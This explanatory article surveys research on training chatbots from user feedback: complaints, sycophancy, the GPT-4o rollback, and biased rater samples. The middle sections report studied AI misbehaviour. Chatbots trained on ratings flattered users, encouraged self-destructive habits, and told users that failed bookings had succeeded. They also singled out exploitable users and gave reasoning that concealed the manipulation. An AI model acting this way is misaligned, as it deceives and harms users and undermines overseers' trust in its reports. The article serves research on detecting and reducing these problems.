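Shi and colleagues used the complaints as well. GPT-4 summarized what each dissatisfied user wanted and wrote a new answer to fit, producing 20,281 preference pairs. When GPT-4 judged answers without these summaries, it didn't reliably favor the ones written to fit what the user wanted. With the summary as a checklist, it preferred GPT-4's rewrites more than 70% of the time, but those of smaller models only about half the time.

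### What Meta's method achieved

Jin and colleagues tested RLHI on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. They trained it on WildChat conversations, not on chats with Meta AI, so their results don't show what Meta does with its own users' corrections. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model simulated 100 WildChat users and compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The other test, AlpacaEval, doesn't take individual users into account.

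| Llama 3.1 8B trained on | Win rate in the WildChat test | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Answers scored without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Answers scored with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Models trained without complaints or personas also improved a lot over the original model, so the large gains don't measure what users contributed. Using the complaint added 5.7 percentage points in the WildChat test and only 0.5 on AlpacaEval. Using the persona for scoring added 3.4 and 0.9 points, respectively. Information about what users wanted therefore made the model better at pleasing those users, but hardly better in general.

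Ten people also compared answers from the trained and original models, and chose the trained models' answers 73% to 74% of the time. This supports o3's assessment that the training helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the users' contribution.

Filtering mattered more than the complaints. Without it, training on rewrites improved the WildChat result by only 2.5 points instead of about 23. The filter relied on an existing reward model, so the method still depended on judgments from outside the conversations. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's logged answers with Llama's to avoid training on GPT output, so a user's request for a shorter answer could be paired with an answer the user had never seen.

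RLHI also raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback came from simulated users because Jin and colleagues had no public conversations in which people corrected complex reasoning. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to math problems from a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the first wrong step with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Many real users who ask for help with a math problem couldn't do that. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but it relied on annotators to find the errors.

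### When the complaint makes training worse

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a complaint is useful, or only the fact that somebody complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to random prompts, to prompts that had led to complaints (without showing it the complaints), and to those same prompts with the complaints included. They fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate the answers. The table gives their results for WildChat. Higher scores are better.

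| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions with one follow-up each. It gave the worst results of the three on WildBench, which has much longer and harder requests from real users, and Vicuna ended up below its starting point. With LMSYS conversations, the complaints helped Vicuna on MT-Bench, made no difference to Mistral there, and hurt both models on WildBench.

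Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. In the honeybee example, the model learned to shorten an answer when the user hadn't asked for brevity. The same habit could give a user who wants a full literature review too short an answer.

These findings can be reconciled with Meta's. Jin and colleagues filtered their rewrites, tied them to personas, and trained on pairs rather than by imitation, which should reduce the damage. Yet even the user complaints they used added almost nothing on a general test. A correction is best seen as information about what one person wanted at one moment, and it becomes less reliable when a developer applies it to everyone.

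### Why corrections are noisy

Much of the noise comes from users stating their wishes only after seeing an answer. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay, got a shorter one, and complained "i said 2000 + word". The essay was too short, but the original request had no plus sign. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to measure how common this problem is. Given only the original WildChat prompt, the model scored the answer based on the complaint higher than one written without it 9% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 44% of the time.

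Users also complain about good answers and praise bad ones. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. Others object when a model rightly refuses. *WildReward* found 572 such objections among its 186,000 training examples (0.3%) and corrected their labels. Without this correction, and with everything else unchanged, its smaller reward model's accuracy at recognizing justified refusals dropped from 90% to 29%.

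A repeated request isn't always a complaint. Gupta and colleagues describe users who ask for versions of the same story again and again, sometimes for months. Some are probably dissatisfied, but the researchers argue that many enjoy the variations. A classifier that treats every repetition as a failure would penalize a model for stories that users liked.

The classifiers also make many mistakes. In conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had read by hand, only 58 of the 134 passages their automatic method flagged as feedback were correct. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt, but on fully labeled conversations it still found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Some traffic may not come from people having conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge traffic spikes in later versions of WildChat and avoids most of them by using only conversations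 from before September 2024.

Corrections also reveal only the errors that people notice. Someone who believes a date the chatbot made up will thank it or move on, so the log will contain no sign of the error.

### Newer methods that skip the rewrite

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the classifier and the rewrite. They give the model the user's follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it is judging. For token number i, the training signal is

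Aᵢ = ln(π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)),

where x is the conversation, o is the follow-up and yᵢ is the token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the model gave "water" a probability of 0.5 before seeing the objection and 0.05 after, the signal is ln 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The word "YES" is still appropriate, so its probability shouldn't fall in the same way. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing, which removes one source of noise.

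After training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback, the model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and made small gains on the other tests. When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it reached only 50.7% and got slightly worse at difficult math and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish honest corrections from manipulation, so a persistent user could push the model towards unsafe behavior.

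*WildReward* uses follow-ups to train a reward model instead. It sorts them into four levels, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and the model estimates the probability that an answer will rate above each of the first three. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. Training against this score raised Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval result from 33.1% to 41.3%, compared with 37.9% for a conventional reward model. The gain almost vanished when the reward model scored a fixed set of answers in advance rather than new ones during training. This suggests that old complaints can still be useful if they are used to train a reward model that can score a new model's answers.

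Developers can also use conversations to train a model to imitate users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants trained with simulated users. The assistants did better on WildBench when the simulator was fine-tuned on human data than when it was a language model prompted to play a user. The differences were largest in open-ended tasks, where the assistant has to adapt to what the person wants as the conversation develops.

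## When training on approval makes models flatter and mislead

Users usually rate an answer within seconds of reading it, long before its effects appear. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a plan to open a restaurant, and clicks thumbs-up when it calls the plan brilliant. If the restaurant fails a year later, the feedback system has no way to link the failure to the praise. A warning about the rent would have helped this person more, but they might have given it a thumbs-down.

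Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why ratings can reward bad answers. People like having their views confirmed, and harm may show up only after they have rated the answer. They often can't see what the chatbot did, such as whether it really booked a flight. A few may rate dishonestly to steer the model towards harmful behavior.

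Training on approval causes few problems in most conversations, because clear and correct answers also tend to please people. But it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, and flattery may earn it more easily than accuracy does. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, describes one likely result, a model that learns to confuse emotional support with agreement. For example, someone frightened that the neighbors are spying on them may need comfort without the model agreeing that it's happening.

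Ratings from real users show signs of this gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the chatbot. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Yet some people who sent romantic or family messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it.

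This is only a correlation, and people may give more thumbs-up in personal conversations for other reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that some users may want someone else to decide for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

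A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total and the main reward the other 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70. The flattering answer can win even if no one meant to reward flattery and the main reward still scores it lower.

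OpenAI's checks of the update mostly looked good, including its standard tests of the model's behavior and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. In A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the product. These measures closely resemble the reward that OpenAI had just added, so the test could show that users liked the model but was poorly suited to catching flattery.

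Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

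Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of this behavior could affect many of them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

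In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each of the changes, not only the thumbs ratings, may have contributed, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes an effect of memory more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models at Meta and found that a matching description of the user, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

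The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted a version containing an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI's first fix was a change to the system prompt, but this doesn't prove that the prompt was the cause, because a new instruction can also suppress behavior that came from training.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). According to passages quoted on ziyunli's personal website, OpenAI had used people's choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it hardly improved on internal tests of science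 or reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers therefore kept using these choices in later updates, although some colleagues warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

This account relies on people involved in the training, but OpenAI's explanation mentions only the new thumbs reward. Both could be true, since OpenAI could have added the thumbs reward to a model that had already learned from users' choices. If so, OpenAI had been training on user feedback for some time before the April update added more.

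OpenAI promised to treat bad behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These promises did not include removing thumbs ratings from training.

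### Annotators reward agreement too

Researchers suspected that training on human ratings encouraged flattery well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. When a user replied that an answer didn't seem right, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

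To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 preference pairs from a dataset Anthropic had collected from paid crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

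Reward models trained partly on such data showed the same mixed preferences. Sharma, Tong and their colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher almost half the time. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to false beliefs attributed to someone else.

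Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, two forms declined. A reward that favors both truth and agreement can make a model more or less sycophantic, and the 2023 study left open what determines which happens.

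### When optimization raises sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer that question mathematically. They start from a known solution to the RLHF formula. If training worked perfectly, the finished model would give each answer the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The other symbols are the same as before, with π₀ for the model at the start, r for the reward, and β for the penalty on drifting from the start. In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimization.

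Now take a prompt in which the user says something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the probability that the original model agrees. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its corrections. After training, the probability of agreement is

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀).

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

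Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 62% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores about 0.5 higher. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share the other, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 1, this factor is 1.65, and agreement rises from 20% to 29%. With β at 0.1, the factor is 148, and agreement rises to 97%. The model then agrees far more often than raters preferred agreement, because training maximizes the score rather than matching how often people chose each answer.

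Real answers vary in score, so the strength of optimization can determine whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one unusually good correction in ten scores 3. Agreement scores higher on average, so weak optimization increases sycophancy. But under stronger optimization, with β at 0.5, m₁ (for agreement) is about 7 and m₀ (for corrections) is about 41 because the excellent corrections dominate the average, so sycophancy falls. If a few very persuasive flattering answers get the top scores instead, strong optimization can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

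Shapira and colleagues trace the effect under gentle training back to the raters. They take the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, and average them over all such pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model learns to favor agreement. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without teaching the reward model to favor it, provided they overwhelmingly reject a few of the agreeing answers.

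The researchers then checked how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions that included a user's mistaken suggestion or objection, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three openly available reward models scored the answers, and the agreeing ones had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

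This measurement also predicted how optimization affected sycophancy. The researchers had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The percentages are rough. The agreeing answers came from a model told to support the user, and the corrections came from one told to be accurate. The two groups may therefore also have differed in warmth or confidence, which could have affected their scores regardless of whether the answer agreed with the user. In one of the prompts, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly a failure. The three reward models are also small compared with those that large companies may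 use. On most prompts, the correction scored higher than the agreeing answer.

### A penalty for agreeing

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The right size for a given prompt is

λ = β · ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the raters' bias exactly, and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible correction, in the sense that no other model meets the limit on agreement while staying closer to the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

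They did not train a model with the penalty, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Agreement is difficult to detect because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support that belief merely by leaving out the facts against it. A detector will therefore make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. Someone also has to know that the user's claim is false, which is harder in a quarrel between friends than for a trivia question. Even a perfect penalty would only keep sycophancy from rising above the original 20%.

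### Do users reward agreement more than annotators?

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will tend to prefer an answer that confirms this, while an independent rater may know it is false. If this is right, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should produce more sycophantic models than training on ratings from annotators who judge answers to other people's prompts.

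Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public collections of human choices between answers, using a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
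| Who judged | Users of an open website | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was also harmless, since people should like an answer that confirms a correct fact. More worryingly, the bottom row shows that Chatbot Arena users clearly favored answers that sided with them on moral or personal claims that did not hold up. On such claims, Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that did not side with them.

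This fits the conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. A person voting for a favorite chatbot may apply a different standard from someone taking part in a study of values. The crowdworkers were paid, yet they favored agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's users did overall, so payment doesn't by itself remove the bias, though asking people the right question might.

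### Flattery from earlier stages of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether ratings explain all sycophancy, as the GPT-4o episode might suggest. They used three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, how often it sided with the user's opinions, and how much it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

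| Test | Model | Base model (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Sharing the user's opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
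| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, with three of them involving OLMo 3. Most of the increase in the advice test came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. OLMo 3's biggest increase on opinions, almost 12 points, came after preference training, in a final stage with automatically checked rewards.

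Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than people's preferences. They looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophancy and found that the fine-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly as the preference data did. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But in the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones, so preference training did push the models towards agreement.

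The study doesn't fully rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other language models that had themselves been through preference training, so a bias in older ratings could have reached the new models indirectly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one early study found sycophancy in models fresh from pretraining, but a later check of OpenAI's base models did not. None of the three models in the table is a commercial chatbot trained on its own users' clicks, the kind of training that went wrong with GPT-4o. Preference training often has little effect on sycophancy, but a badly weighted reward can still have a large one.

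### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a model might do if it were trained only to get a thumbs-up. They could not ethically test this on real people, so they had language models play the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users and received positive or negative ratings. The researchers then trained it on the best and worst conversations using KTO, the method that trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used the updated model in the next round, much as a company might retrain a model on its latest feedback.

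The researchers created 128,000 opening situations of four types. A user discussed a personal problem as if with a therapist, asked whether to try something risky, asked about politics, or wanted to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users tended to reward answers that gave them what they wanted at that moment.

Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage self-destructive habits when users hoped it would, and to leave out the dangers of risky choices. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. It often reported failed bookings as successful, since the user couldn't see the error. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behavior.

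At first, all the simulated users were easy to exploit, which is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy. The team therefore repeated that experiment with only 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to identify them while behaving well with the other 98%. If a model had to give everyone the same answer, the sensible majority's feedback would outweigh the rest. But a chatbot can use what each person has written about themselves, and it gets the most approval by adapting its answers to each person. A company that checked average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

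Adding standard safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the chatbot's scores on public tests, which made the model look safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting the behavior. After training in which 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than before.

Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better and often reduced the damage. But the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking task, filtering stopped it from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. That is harder to recognize as deception, because a good travel assistant might mention the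 weather too.

When the researchers let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer therefore couldn't rely on that reasoning to detect the problem. The justifications don't prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an answer.

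Simulations can show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers decided what the exploitable users would reward, and nobody knows how many real people would rate answers that way. They acknowledge that one setup was unrealistic because users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so users had little time to discover a lie or regret a decision. The chatbot also learned mainly from approval, whereas commercial developers combine approval with rewards for accuracy and safety. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on real users' heart reactions along with such rewards, said goodbye too often but did not become manipulative.

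### What users' ratings are good for

Users' ratings remain useful because only the user knows, for example, whether instructions for repairing a boiler worked. Even while explaining its mistake, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' reactions also helped expose the GPT-4o problem, which OpenAI's tests had missed. The company's staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend after the release.

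Paid annotators have a clear advantage because the model usually knows nothing about them. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can then learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, not ones adapted to one person's weaknesses. But paid annotators also reward agreement, and a confident explanation of something they don't understand can fool them.

Replacing people with AI judges may not solve the problem either, because a well-meant sentence in a judge's instructions can bring back the bias that the judge was supposed to remove. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for basing rewards on explicit rules or oversight by models. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges, judge instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played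 those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

A better approach may be to treat praise and complaints differently. Developers can examine the conversation behind a complaint and discard the complaint if the user was angry at a justified correction. Praise is riskier to use as a direct reward, because users click the same button whether the model helped or flattered them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid and rebalancing it before training, so that a model is rewarded for agreeing mainly when the user is right.

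OpenAI still wants to learn from its users' reactions. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo to staff in late 2025, about seven months after the rollback. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that has made ChatGPT more or less sycophantic, since a newer model may flatter less because of better data, new tests or a different system prompt.

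## Whose preferences end up in the model

A model trained on users' reactions learns from only some of the people it will serve. Many people never use the product. Some users have opted out of training or have business accounts that exempt them, and most of the others rarely rate an answer. Training then pools the remaining reactions into a single score, even when people want opposite things. There is good public evidence on who uses ChatGPT and how pooling works, but very little on who opts out of training or who rates answers.

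### Who uses the product

ChatGPT's users are the best documented. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by economists at OpenAI and several universities, estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. In the first months after its launch, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine first names, according to passages quoted in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's blog post about the study.

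That gap has closed. Typically feminine names made up 37% of the names that could be classified in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with such names now account for most usage, and that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English. The balance varies widely by country. Users with feminine names send more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil and Poland, but fewer in Pakistan and Mali.

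Age is less balanced. In the NBER study, 18- to 25-year-olds sent about 46% of the messages from adults who had given their age. In early 2026, people under 35 still sent the largest share, although older users' share was growing, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Younger people may be more willing to state their age, as the blog post suggests, which would exaggerate their share.

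These figures are estimates because OpenAI infers gender from first names, using a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it share a gender. Many of its statistics also count messages, so someone who sends 50 a day has 50 times the weight of someone who sends one. Message counts may be more relevant to training, since companies train on messages. Training on messages also gives more influence to people who stay, since users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

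About three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations on personal accounts involve practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and a small share involve programming. The old picture of chatbot users as mostly male programmers no longer fits ChatGPT. The users of coding assistants, however, are mostly people who write software.

### Whose conversations may enter training

Companies mostly keep business customers' data out of training, but the training data still includes work. About 30% of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts concern work. The share is 57% for people in computer-related jobs and 40% for people in non-professional ones. A model can therefore learn about work from people who do it on personal accounts, such as freelancers and employees whose firms don't provide business accounts, but it learns less from people whose firms do.

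None of the large chatbot companies appears to publish how many users refuse to let their chats be used for training, or who those users are. OpenAI could easily do so, since the files it releases for researchers already divide messages by age group, type of name, topic, country and subscription plan, though not by whether the user allows training. The latest version, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026 and leaves out business accounts and Codex.

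People who opt out of training probably know more about privacy settings than average, or have more reason to care about them. A therapist who uses ChatGPT to think through a difficult session has a strong reason to opt out, and so does someone with an illness they haven't told their family about. If many such people opt out, the model is trained on fewer of the conversations in which a careless answer could do the most harm. This is a guess about who opts out, and outsiders can't check it without figures from the companies.

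### Who reacts

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when people who give feedback differ from those who don't. Measuring it requires knowing who is in each group, but Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that the number and characteristics of ChatGPT users who give feedback are not public.

In their own survey of 526 users, daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have typed a comment. Both links were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Region had a slightly stronger link to typed comments, at 0.19, but otherwise the types of feedback were spread fairly evenly across demographic groups. Familiarity with AI may therefore matter more than age or gender. However, the researchers had sought out people who gave feedback, so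 they couldn't measure what share of each group gives it.

More than half of the respondents who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. At Meta, only about one message in a thousand got a heart. These figures measure different things, and people may overestimate how often they click, but the gap is so large that a small group of habitual raters could be giving much of the feedback. Among the 78 respondents who had never used any of the three feedback methods, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they hadn't known about them.

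People are also selective about which conversations they rate. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding, or treating the chatbot as a companion. A company with a perfectly balanced group of raters could still learn mostly about these kinds of conversation.

### How a minority can outvote the majority

A small example shows how much rating habits can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, spread evenly over its users. Group A makes up 20% of users and rates 5% of the answers it gets, while group B makes up 80% and rates 0.5%. In group A, 80% of people like long answers, compared with 30% in group B. Assume for simplicity that every rating reveals whether the rater likes long answers.

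| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Ratings given | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Ratings that favor long answers | 800 | 120 | 920 |
| Weight of each rating | 20 | 200 | |
| Ratings after weighting | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Weighted ratings that favor long answers | 16,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |

Group A supplies 1,000 of the 1,400 ratings, or 71%. Only 40% of users like long answers, yet 66% of the ratings favor them. If the company turned these ratings into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, long answers would score 0.65 higher than short ones, whereas they would score 0.41 lower if every user's taste counted equally. A model trained on the company's scores would learn to write long answers even though most users want short ones.

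Collecting more ratings doesn't help. With 100 times as many, the share would still be 66%, and the company would be more confident in the wrong number.

The last three rows of the table show a correction that survey researchers often use. The company weights each rating by 1 divided by the group's rating rate, so a rating from group A counts 1/0.05 = 20 times and one from group B counts 1/0.005 = 200 times. Each rating then also represents the answers that similar people left unrated. The weighted share that favors long answers is 40%, which is correct.

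### When weighting fails

The repair works only if, within each group, the people who rate have the same tastes as those who don't. Suppose that in group B, people who prefer long answers rate 1% of the answers they get, while everyone else rates about 0.29%. The group's overall rate is still 0.5%, and it still gives 400 ratings, but 240 of them now favor long answers instead of 120. After weighting, the result is 64%, which is almost as wrong as before, even though the company correctly used the information it had.

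Survey research suggests that this problem is common. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used a labor market survey linked to administrative records on the whole population, which showed how people who ignored the survey were doing. They differed a lot from those who answered, and the differences remained after correcting for observable characteristics. A chatbot company that weights ratings by age and country should expect similar differences between users who rate answers and users who don't, because a taste for long answers may have little to do with age or country.

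Weighting also makes the result less precise. Each rating from group B counts as much as ten from group A, so a few mistaken clicks in group B can move the total. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted ratings would be as informative by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For these 1,400 ratings, that is 100,000² / 16,400,000, or about 610. Weighting can't correct for a group that never rates anything.

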